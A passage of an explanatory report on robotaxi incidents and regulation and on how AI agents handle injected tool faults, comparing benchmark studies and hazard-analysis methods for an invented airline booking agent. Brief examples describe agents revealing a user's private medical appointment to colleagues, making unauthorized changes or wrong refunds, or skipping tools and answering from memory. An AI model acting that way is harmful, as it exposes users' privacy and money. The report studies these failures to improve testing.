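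Similar problems continued in the fall. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reported eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or injury. In a separate incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too.

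The company also recalled its 4,488 vehicles twice on the same day, once over the closed lanes and once over cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. NHTSA is separately examining how Waymo cars behave around school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported on November 9 that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles.

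### When stopping is a hazard

Stopping is the usual safe state because a stopped car cannot run into anything, but other people may need the space it occupies. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station protects its passenger but delays the fire crew. The Cruise car, by contrast, should have stayed exactly where it was. A fixed preference for stopping or for pulling over cannot handle both cases, because the right choice depends on what is under, behind and around the car.

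Walker Smith argues that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition, its term for the safe state, should include a minimum standard. A car at level 4 of the industry's automation scale needs no human supervision in the conditions it is designed for. He would arguably no longer classify a car as level 4 if it paused in a live lane while waiting for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not. Under his proposal, an approver would have to check where a car stops as well as whether it stops.

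*Regulating Robotaxis* (Walker Smith and Wansley, 2026) points out that Waymo deploys its vehicles only in fleets. The cars in a fleet share software, remote staff and communications, so one event can stop many of them at the same time.

The average stalled time per car doesn't show how many cars stall at once. For example, one fleet of 1,000 cars might have exactly one car stalled at any time throughout the year. Another fleet of the same size might have no stalls all year except during a power cut that stops all 1,000 cars for 8.76 hours. Both fleets total 8,760 stalled hours, or 8.76 per car, but a city can tow away one car at a time, whereas 1,000 cars stalled at once could block ambulances all over the city. Even a smaller cluster can burden the emergency services. Fortune (2026) reported that at a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll,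 complained that responders had to move stalled robotaxis themselves and were becoming "default roadside assistance".

### New rules for emergencies

Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Senate Bill 2807, the 2025 state law on authorizing driverless vehicles, describes such a plan as guidance for emergency workers, including how to contact the operator's support staff and how to tow the car. The plan helps firefighters deal with a stalled robotaxi, but it provides much less evidence about whether robotaxis will stay out of their way.

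California's DMV approved regulations in April 2026 that set measurable deadlines for robotaxi companies. According to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), the rules took effect on July 1 and require companies to answer a dedicated emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to install two-way communication in every vehicle. First responders can also issue an emergency geofence, an electronic boundary around an area robotaxis must avoid. Congressman Kevin Mullin has proposed similar national rules, which would allow two minutes to comply with a geofence. A regulator could check these deadlines in a drill. Testing a single call would be as inadequate as testing one car at one dark signal, so the drill would have to include many calls at once and, ideally, a partial loss of communications.

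At the federal level, NHTSA is developing performance standards for automated driving. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency's press release accompanying the letter, says the standards must meet the strict objectivity requirements of US vehicle safety law. This could make their tests more precise than those in the UN rules.

In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, an opinion article for Streetsblog USA, Tsipursky (2026) argues that these federal standards should cover exceptional situations as well as ordinary driving. Manufacturers would first identify high-risk conditions in which normal road rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary street layouts or the safety of people outside the car. They would then demonstrate what the vehicle does in each condition and when its confidence drops. Remote operators would have defined powers, with a log of their actions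 and a quick way to withdraw their authority. Tsipursky also wants the public to have a plain-language "safety contract" describing how robotaxis behave around ambulances, school buses and blocked lanes. Regulators would judge the vehicle by its demonstrated behavior and would not need to inspect the software.

The proposal addresses the police officer's hand signal and the closed lane well. It would probably have caught the Cruise fault only if someone had thought to test a collision that leaves a person under the car. It would not necessarily have prevented the San Francisco gridlock, because Waymo's cars already had a reasonable rule for dark signals and could have shown it in a test. Waymo lacked the capacity to confirm thousands of the cars' decisions in one day. Tsipursky would limit what remote operators can do, and a regulator would also need to test how many cars they can help at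 once.

### The average benefit and the missing exposure counts

Supporters of robotaxis reply that such incidents are few and that the cars save lives on average. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded to the IIHS study in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that regulators should judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than overreact to "a single viral video". Waymo estimates that, at 4 million miles a week, its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, taking the whole fleet off the road for a month would lead to about four more such crashes.

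This is a strong argument against banning robotaxis. Blocked ambulances and similar incidents would have to have caused about 55 additional serious injuries to cancel the benefit in Waymo's figures. Nothing in the public record suggests that they have, although nobody systematically counts the harm from delayed ambulances. But regulators can also limit their restrictions to the settings where a fleet performs badly. California barred Waymo from freeways but left it on surface streets, where the company had measured its 95% reduction, so the freeway ban gave up none of that measured benefit.

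The incidents are harder to interpret because the number of opportunities for them is mostly unknown. The relevant rate is

rate of mishandling = situations mishandled ÷ situations encountered.

For the freeway closures, the number of incidents is public, but not the number of closed lanes Waymo cars encountered. The 11 incidents would be a failure rate of 1% if the cars encountered 1,100 closed lanes in those weeks, and 0.01% if they encountered 110,000. For the power cut, Waymo published the number of dark signals its cars crossed, 7,000, but not how many cars stalled. If crossings and stalls are both counted as attempts, 70 stalls would be a failure rate of about 1%, and 700 about 9%. NHTSA's letter doesn't include the number of closed lanes encountered or the number of stalls.

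Without these counts, nobody can confirm that performance is "backsliding". Waymo drove more than four times as many driverless miles between January 2025 and June 2026 as in the previous four years, so responders would have seen many more incidents even if each car had behaved as before. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the choice of measure can change the direction of a trend. The number of autonomous vehicle incidents in its database rose slightly over time, while the rate per million miles driven in California fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. Even mileage is a poor denominator for emergencies, because the number of emergency scenes a car meets can vary widely over the same distance. There is also no benchmark for how often human drivers block fire trucks.

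Waymo has a very low rate of serious crashes but has repeatedly failed around emergencies and closed roads, so even without exposure counts, it is clear that a good average does not prove good behavior in these conditions. The cases cannot establish whether safer fleets generally handle emergencies better or worse than less safe ones. That would require both overall crash rates and emergency failure rates for many systems, and even the overall crash rate is public only for Waymo.

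## Do routine scores predict how agents handle faults?

Software agents are easier to compare than robotaxi fleets because a tester can run many models on the same tasks with and without injected faults. Six research teams have done this, and their results seem to conflict. One team found that most models handle broken tools almost perfectly, while another found that faults cut the agents' score by 60%. Much of the conflict comes from treating three separate questions as one.

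### Three questions and two measures

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Do all agents get worse under faults? | Each agent's score with and without faults |
| Do better agents keep a larger share of their score? | Routine scores and resilience ratios |
| Does the ranking of agents stay the same? | The ranking by routine score and the ranking under faults |

The resilience ratio is the share of its performance that a system keeps:

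resilience ratio = score under injected faults ÷ score without them.

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% under faults has a ratio of 0.75. One that completes 40% of its tasks with or without faults has a perfect ratio of 1, although it fails most of the time.

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

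where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose that three agents complete 90%, 80% and 70% of their tasks, and that faults reduce these scores to 60%, 56% and 52%. The ranking stays the same, so ρ is 1, but the best agent keeps only 67% of its score while the weakest keeps 74%. A stable ranking therefore does not show that better agents are more resilient, or that any of them is good enough, since an approver might require 80% under faults.

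### How far scores fall

The size of the drop depends heavily on the kind of fault. A loud fault produces an error signal, such as an error message, while a quiet fault returns a plausible but wrong result without one. The airline's flight search fails loudly if it times out, and quietly if it returns half of the available flights as though the list were complete. Faults also differ in persistence. A transient fault passes by itself, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a permanent one lasts until somebody repairs it.

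Faults reduce performance least when the tasks are simple and the faults are obvious. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) ran 1,280 trials with two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 20 tasks such as booking a meeting or the cheapest flight. When timeouts were the only fault, agents completed 98.75% of the tasks. They completed 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service refuses requests because the agent has sent too many. Each figure comes from 80 trials, so the best and worst results differ by only four trials.

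Rabanser and colleagues tested a much broader panel of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general tasks involving web browsing and file handling. The team injected faults into software interfaces, authentication and tool calls with a fixed probability of 0.2. Most models came close to the maximum resilience ratio. The models differed much more clearly when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription".

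*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 382 professional tasks, including emergency triage and customs processing, with another AI model simulating the tools. Runs with faults had two per task by default, all transient and each lasting two consecutive tool calls. The nine models averaged 67.5% without faults and 62.6% when the faults were timeouts and server errors. The average fell to 53.4% when the tools instead returned truncated lists, missing fields or outdated values.

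Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a harsher mixture of problems in *AgentNoiseBench*. They took common problems from records of real interactions and tuned a generator to disrupt a strong reference agent as much as possible while keeping every task solvable. Their tool faults include failed calls and incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded results. They tested 17 models, eight of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 25 configurations. On customer-service tasks, the average success rate across configurations fell from 64% to 42%.

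The largest losses occurred when faults did not go away. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, injected faults through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They took the mix of faults from incidents that developers had reported, and 91% of it was permanent. The experiment combined

2 models × 3 agent frameworks × 3 conditions × 25 tasks × 3 repetitions = 1,350 runs.

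An agent framework is the software around the model that passes on tool results and controls the next step. Agents ran under three conditions: no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector that produced faults. The second condition checked whether the injector itself disturbed the agents. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 with the faults. These averages count unfinished runs as zero, but scores still fell 57% among runs that finished both with and without faults.

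*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) varies two properties of faults separately, whether they are loud or quiet and whether they are transient or permanent. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, and runs every task without a fault and then with each of the four combinations. The injected response is the same for every model, so no model scores better because it happened to get easier faults.

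| Study and type of fault | Average without faults | Average with faults | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, loud and transient | 67.5% | 62.6% | 93% |
| Hu and colleagues, quiet and transient | 67.5% | 53.4% | 79% |
| Wang and colleagues, mixed, customer service | 64% | 42% | 66% |
| Iannillo and colleagues, mostly permanent | 8.08 of 10 | 3.23 of 10 | 40% |
| Zhu and colleagues, all four kinds equally | 61% | 23% | 38% |

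Agents almost always score lower under faults. Wang and colleagues tested 25 configurations on three groups of tasks, and scores fell in 74 of the 75 comparisons. All nine models that Hu and colleagues tested did worse under quiet faults. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.3% with loud, transient faults and 72.3% without them, and two of the Qwen models in ToolMaze also gained a fraction of a point under such faults. These gains are too small to mean that faults help, but they show that some agents lose nothing measurable when a tool fails openly and then recovers.

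### Why the size of the drop varies

Retrying explains much of the difference. Suppose that each call fails with a probability of 0.2, independently of earlier calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task will meet at least one fault in 89% of its tasks (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). But if it retries each failed call up to twice, the chance that a given step still fails is only 0.2³, or 0.8%, so it will score close to its maximum. If the fault is permanent, retrying doesn't help, and the agent has to find another tool or stop.

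A quiet fault produces no error message to prompt a retry, even when the fault is transient and the agent could fix it by retrying. ToolMaze shows both effects. Zhu and colleagues count a recovery when an agent retries successfully, uses an alternative or sensibly abandons an impossible task. The table gives average recovery rates for agents whose instructions warned them that tools might fail.

| | Transient | Permanent |
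|---|---|---|
| **Loud** | 81% | 38% |
| **Quiet** | 28% | 18% |

Making a loud, transient fault quiet lowers performance by 54 percentage points, even though one more call would have fixed either version. Making the loud fault permanent lowers it by 43 points. Timeouts are loud and transient, so a study that injects mainly timeouts is mostly testing the easiest of the four combinations of loud or quiet and transient or permanent.

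Obvious faults can do more damage than subtle ones. Wang and colleagues found that failed calls were the most damaging of the tool faults they tested, with an average score of 0.31, while incomplete and padded results did less harm. Their failed-call category includes unavailable tools and outside services. The low score is probably because many of these failures persisted after a retry, as the permanent ones in ToolMaze did, but the team did not test the effect of persistence separately.

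The number of faults also affects scores. When Hu and colleagues raised it from one per task to four, with a mixture of loud and quiet faults, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 71.5% to 60.2%. In other experiments, the number of faults an agent encounters depends on its behavior. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, one framework encountered 8.6 faults per run and another only 1.8, largely because they made different numbers of tool calls. No fault occurred in about 12% of the runs with the injector switched on, and excluding those runs increases the drop in scores from 60% to 67%.

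An agent can also keep a high score by avoiding its tools. In one run, an agent converted every unit from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for tool use. Converting units from memory may do no harm, but an airline would not want an agent to rely on yesterday's seat availability.

### Do better agents keep a larger share?

The results of Rabanser and colleagues cannot settle this question, because nearly all of their ratios are close to 1. They also cap the ratio at 1, so an agent that happens to do better under faults gets the same value as one that does equally well with and without them. The cap is reasonable, since an agent should not get extra credit for doing better under faults, but it removes some of the little variation there is between agents.

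The scores published by Hu and colleagues vary more.

| Model | No faults | Loud faults | Quiet faults | Share kept under quiet faults | Rank without faults | Rank under quiet faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 70.4% | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 73.3% | 63.1% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 68.1% | 53.9% | 75% | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.0% | 51.6% | 74% | 4 | 6 |
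| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 59.9% | 56.0% | 80% | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 62.8% | 45.0% | 70% | 6 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 50.0% | 40.6% | 63% | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 59.4% | 52.6% | 84% | 8 | 5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 52.9% | 47.1% | 87% | 9 | 7 |

The best model keeps the largest share, but the worst keeps almost as much, and those in the middle keep the least. The rank correlation between the routine score and the share kept is 0.23. With only nine models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8.

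The same calculation is possible for two of the other studies. ToolMaze gives two results because Zhu and colleagues ran their agents both with standard instructions and with the warning that tools might fail.

| Study and conditions | Systems | Routine score and share kept | Routine score and score under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, loud faults | 9 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Hu and colleagues, quiet faults | 9 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
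| Wang and colleagues, customer service | 25 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues, other interactive tasks | 25 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Wang and colleagues, search questions | 25 | −0.14 | 0.94 |
| Zhu and colleagues, standard instructions | 9 | −0.47 | 0.65 |
| Zhu and colleagues, with a warning | 9 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

The correlations between routine score and the share of it kept under faults range from −0.47 to 0.51. Chance lowers them somewhat. A lucky fault-free run raises an agent's routine score and lowers the share kept, because the routine score is that share's denominator. Even so, a correction for this would have to be large for the correlations to show that better agents are reliably more resilient.

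Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing models with and without extended reasoning. They report that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models often treat a corrupted result as a clue and build an argument around it. The models' scores under tool faults are more mixed than this suggests. On customer-service tasks, configurations with extended reasoning kept 69% of their score on average, while the others kept 62%. On search questions, those with extended reasoning kept 78% and the others kept 82%.

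Model size is easy to confuse with routine performance. Iannillo and colleagues compared two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger model did not keep a greater share of its score under faults. The estimated difference in that share was −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could still have a moderate advantage. The experiment provides evidence about size but very little about whether a better routine score comes with greater resilience, because the two models scored almost the same in runs that finished without faults (8.37 for the larger and 8.13 for the smaller).

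Zhu and colleagues found that among six open models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.85 more points of routine success but only 4.88 more points of recovery. This fits the idea that recovery is a partly separate skill. However, the trend does not appear among the three Qwen models, which range from 27 billion to 397 billion parameters but all completed about 42% of tasks without faults and 17% with them. Differences between model families may therefore account for much of the apparent effect of size.

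### Does the ranking stay the same?

Rankings are more stable than ratios. For quiet faults in the study by Hu and colleagues, the squared differences in rank add up to 30, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 30) ÷ (9 × 80) = 0.75.

An approver choosing between two of the nine models by routine score would have picked the one that did better under quiet faults in 29 of the 36 possible pairs, or about four times out of five. The estimate is loose, since a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.1 to 0.95.

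Some of the changes in rank are probably noise. Hu and colleagues repeated their fault-free test on eight of the nine agents, using a different AI model to simulate the tools. That change alone reversed the order of 4 of the 28 pairs of agents, while quiet faults reversed 5. Other differences are larger and harder to attribute to noise. GLM-5 scored slightly below Kimi K2.5 without faults but 12 points above it with quiet ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were less than a point apart without faults, so a buyer might have considered them equivalent, but quiet faults widened the gap to 9 points.

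In Wang and colleagues' data, the rankings with and without faults agree even more closely, with correlations of about 0.9 for all three groups of tasks. But their configurations completed anywhere from 47% to 87% of customer service tasks without faults, so it is easy to predict that the weakest will stay behind the strongest when faults occur. Among the ten configurations with the highest routine scores, the correlation for customer service drops to 0.41. OpenAI's o3 and GLM-4.5 with extended reasoning both completed 70% of tasks without faults, but under tool faults o3 completed 57% and GLM-4.5 only 49%. The lower correlation is more relevant to buyers, who usually choose among a few good candidates.

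Routine and fault results agree least in ToolMaze. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best routine score, 77%, but ranked fifth under faults with an average of 22%. GPT-5.5 ranked fourth in routine work and first under faults. Zhu and colleagues then added the warning to the instructions, advising agents to check whether results made sense and to stop and report a step that no tool could complete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to 42% and third place, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took first. The ranking under faults therefore depends partly on the instructions. An approver should test the complete agent, with the instructions and framework that customers will use, because a ranking of bare models may not apply to it.

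Frameworks may matter in the same way. Iannillo and colleagues found that agents built with the LangChain framework lost about 0.9 points less under faults than agents built with either of two alternatives, though only one of these differences was statistically significant, and barely. Gupta compared a simple agent design with one that reflects on its mistakes before trying again. The simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52, a gap that chance could explain. Rabanser and colleagues used a single framework for each benchmark, so their results cannot separate the model's resilience from the framework's.

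Routine scores are therefore useful for ruling out weak agents but a poor guide to choosing between strong ones. They also cannot replace a score measured under faults, because even a perfect rank correlation between the two would not show how often an agent fails when faults occur. GPT-5.2 ranked first among the nine models Hu and colleagues tested, both with and without quiet faults, yet it failed to complete 30% of the tasks with quiet faults.

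### The case for relying on routine scores

The best evidence that ordinary performance predicts performance in unfamiliar conditions comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models on everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on images from a different source, rescaling both axes. In many of these comparisons, the models fell near a straight line, across different designs and amounts of training. Nearly all models did worse on the unfamiliar images, but those that did better on familiar images generally did better on unfamiliar ones too. If agents behaved the same way, a tester could measure a few of them under faults, fit a line relating those results to their routine scores, and use it to predict how other agents would handle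 faults from their routine scores alone.

Miller, Taori and colleagues also found much weaker relationships for tissue images from different hospitals and for some kinds of artificial image noise. Later, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues showed that the relationship can reverse, so that models with better accuracy on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models they selected. Before relying on the relationship, an approver would need to check that it holds for the faults in question, which requires testing agents under those faults anyway.

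Agents also differ from image models in a way that could weaken the relationship. When an image model receives a photograph from an unfamiliar camera, its task is the same and the photograph usually still contains the answer. When an agent's payment tool breaks, the information it needs may be missing or false, and the right action may be to stop, which routine tests never reward. The rank correlations for agents loosely fit this explanation. They are high when a tool fails openly and a retry solves the problem, and lower when the agent has to notice that something is wrong. But the studies differ in too many other ways to establish the cause.

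Newer models provide a second argument for trusting general progress. When Rabanser and colleagues checked the customer-service tasks for violations such as unauthorized changes and incorrect refunds, recent models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones, and each company's most capable model complied best. Severe violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But the comparison is between model generations and doesn't measure how one model's violations change when its tools break. A newer booking agent may be less likely to issue a wrong refund on an ordinary day and still charge a customer twice after a timeout.

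Model progress also limits how long these correlations stay valid. Gupta's two models were already old when the other studies appeared, and Wang and colleagues included GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chatbot model. Developers could also train future agents specifically to recover from faults, which might strengthen the link between routine scores and resilience if every developer did it, or weaken it if only some did. An approver who relies on a correlation from last year's models is assuming that this year's developers made the same training choices.

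## Listing the conditions to test

Before testing an agent under faults, an approver must decide which conditions to include. That choice can determine the result, because agents handle brief timeouts far better than lasting faults.

### From the intended use to a test

The list starts from a written statement of what the system is for. The invented airline might write that its agent changes, cancels and refunds tickets for adults traveling on its own flights. Anything else, such as a ticket for a child traveling alone, is outside the agent's operational design domain.

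The next step is to name the losses to avoid. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) list everyone the agent affects, ask what each of them values, and define a loss for each value. For example, customers value their money, so a double charge is a loss. Analysts then work out which behaviors could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements for the agent.

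One example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which overlaps with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues. Every tool works correctly, so an analyst who started by listing broken tools would miss this case.

Finally, each path to a loss has to be described in enough detail for a tester to reproduce it, so "the refund goes wrong" is too vague. In a usable version, the agent requests a $240 refund, the refund tool sends the money but returns a timeout, and the payment ledger is working and shows the refund. The agent must not send a second refund. From this description, the tester knows what to break, what the agent could find out by checking, and what counts as a mistake.

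### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers have two established methods for tracing the paths. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the parts. As Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, analysts divide the system into components, state what each one does, and list how it could fail, why, and with what effect. They then score each failure and plan countermeasures. The score is

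risk priority number = severity × probability × difficulty of detection.

Each factor runs from 1 to 5, so the result lies between 1 and 125. (Sulaman and colleagues print the detection scale the other way round, with 5 for failures that existing checks will almost certainly catch. The usual convention makes more sense here, because it ranks quiet faults above loud ones.) Applied to the airline's refund tool, with invented scores, the method gives:

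| Failure of the refund tool | Effect | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an error without paying | Refund arrives late | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Pays, then times out | Agent may pay twice | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Reports success without paying | Customer waits for money that never comes | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30 |
| Pays the wrong amount and reports success | Airline or customer loses money | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 |

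Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good for listing the conditions to test, and its scores help a team decide where to begin. The scores can also mislead, because a catastrophe rated 5 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 3 for difficulty of detection gets the same 15 points as a nuisance rated 1, 5 and 3.

FMEA has a larger weakness: it examines one cause at a time and covers only parts that fail. Suppose a customer phones the airline and an employee issues a refund, but the booking record updates only overnight. The customer then asks the AI agent for a refund, and the agent finds none on record and sends another. The refund tool worked as instructed, so the table has no row for this case.

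*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the method for AI by adding failures in data, models, human procedures and governance, and, for agents, failures in planning and action. An unclear rule about when to call a supervisor would then itself count as a failure. An analyst would probably find the phone refund this way, but only if somebody thought to list the overnight update as a fault.

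### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses and works back to their causes. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps. First, analysts name the losses and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Second, they draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe, and fourth, why that would happen. The booking agent is a controller, and "issue a refund" is one of its commands.

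| How a command can be unsafe | Refund example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The airline cancels a flight and the agent refunds nobody |
| The controller gives it | The agent refunds a ticket that staff have already refunded |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent refunds a ticket before canceling it, so the customer keeps both the money and the seat |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable to a single refund, which has no duration |

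The second row contains the case that FMEA missed. To explain it, the analyst looks at what the agent believes about the booking. According to Leveson and Thomas, a controller's belief can be wrong because it received false feedback, misread or ignored correct feedback, got the feedback late or not at all, or works in a system that never provides it. The tester can write a separate test for each cause by putting a false entry in the booking record, burying a true one in a long note, delaying the update, or giving the agent no way to see refunds made by phone.

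The method also covers correct commands that have no effect. For example, the agent may correctly issue a refund to a card account the customer has since closed, then tell the customer the money is on its way.

STPA has no step for ranking its findings, and it is laborious. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats its cost, rather than doubt about its value, as the main constraint on its use. Leveson and Thomas write that in comparisons STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. Independent evidence supports only part of that claim. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students analyzed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements than FMEA, but it took these inexperienced analysts longer.

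Sulaman and colleagues applied both STPA and FMEA to a car's automatic braking system. By their count, both methods found 13 of the same hazards, STPA alone found 9, and FMEA alone found 8. Their detailed mapping leaves 11 STPA hazards unmatched because it sometimes matches one STPA hazard to two FMEA hazards. Three-quarters of the hazards that only FMEA found involved a failed component, and none involved an interaction between components. One case study can't settle which method is better, but it is enough to reject the claim that STPA makes FMEA redundant. The airline should use FMEA on each tool and STPA on the agent's riskiest commands, starting with those that move money.

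### The dimensions of a fault model

Both methods produce descriptions in words, but testers need a fault model before they can inject anything. A fault model lists the faults and gives the frequency, duration and visibility of each. Iannillo and colleagues specify separately what fails, how long the fault lasts and which tools it affects. They distinguish six kinds of failure: an explicit error, a wrong result, a result in an invalid format, a small mistake, a delay, and a call that never returns. The kind of failure largely determines how visible it is.

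When a fault begins during a task is just as important for an agent that moves money. A refund tool that fails before paying causes a delay, but one that fails just after paying can cause a double refund. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, most runs had one permanent fault, active from the first tool call. These runs are a fair test of how an agent handles tools that are broken from the start, but they provide little evidence about how it handles tools that fail halfway through a transaction.

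These dimensions multiply quickly. Six kinds of failure, three kinds of persistence, four tools and three stages of a booking make

6 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 216 single faults,

and 23,220 possible pairs. No airline will test them all, so it needs the hazard analysis to pick out the combinations that lead to a loss.

### Conditions other than broken tools

A fault model of the tools still leaves out conditions that arise from customers, instructions and the world outside.

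Some requests fall outside the operational design domain. For example, a parent may ask the agent to book a seat for an eight-year-old traveling alone. Every tool will allow the booking, so the test checks whether the agent recognizes that the request is outside its domain.

Instructions can conflict. After a storm, the airline may post a notice that waives change fees while the agent's standing rules still require it to collect them. The airline has to decide in advance which one takes priority or whom the agent should ask.

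A customer may have an emergency unrelated to the booking. Someone who writes "please move me to tomorrow, I'm at the gate and my chest hurts" is making an ordinary request. Any routine test would score the agent on whether it changed the flight, so the agent could get full marks without mentioning an ambulance.

Several faults can occur at once, especially if they share a cause. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 aircraft battery malfunction in which a cooling system should have removed the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system, so its valves could not move. The airline has the same problem if its refund tool and its handover to staff run on one server, because a server failure would disable both the tool and the handover, which is the agent's safe state. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which analyzed 385 faults from 40 software projects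 by hand, found that failures in agent systems rarely stay within one component.

False assumptions about the environment are the hardest to find because nobody writes them down. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars could not drive off at the other end, and the ferries were stuck until tow trucks came. An equivalent for the booking agent might be the assumption that only the airline can change a ticket, when a partner airline can change it too.

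NASA recommends some simple ways to prompt such ideas. Engineers can negate each planned activity, so that "issue the ticket" becomes "fail to issue the ticket", or write misuse cases describing how a person or an outside force could make the system behave incorrectly. They can also test pairs of actions that undo each other, for example by performing an action, reversing it, and then trying to reverse it again. In a NASA messaging system, this test exposed a fault that could deliver one message twice. For the airline, the sequence would be a charge, a refund and a second refund.

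### Frequencies from incident reports

Once the conditions are listed, the approver needs to know roughly how common they are. Iannillo and colleagues built the largest public source for tool failures. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 open-source repositories of tools that agents can call, and took up to 200 recent problem reports and proposed code changes from each. After they removed duplicates, build problems and reports in other languages, 57,240 discussion threads remained. The AI model GPT-4o sorted these by kind of failure and persistence. As a check, two researchers labeled 117 threads by hand, and the team reports high agreement (Cohen's kappa was 0.93 for kind of failure and 0.80 for persistence, where 1 is perfect agreement).

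Most threads, 42,411 of them, described no failure. The AI model could assign both a kind and a persistence to 13,824 others.

| Kind of failure | Reports | Share of reports | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,841 | 71.2% | 92% |
| Wrong result | 1,889 | 13.7% | 92% |
| Call never returns | 1,134 | 8.2% | 85% |
| Invalid format | 559 | 4.0% | 91% |
| Delay | 209 | 1.5% | 75% |
| Small mistake | 192 | 1.4% | 92% |

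Overall, 91.3% of the failures were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. The quiet ones, wrong results and small mistakes, made up about 15%.

These are shares of reported faults, and developers seldom report a fault that disappears before they can reproduce it. Suppose a tool has 1,000 transient timeouts and 10 permanent faults, and its users report one in a thousand of the timeouts and nine in ten of the permanent faults. The public record will contain one transient fault and nine permanent ones, so permanent faults will make up 90% of the record but only about 1% of the faults that occurred. Quiet faults are probably underreported too, because somebody has to notice them first.

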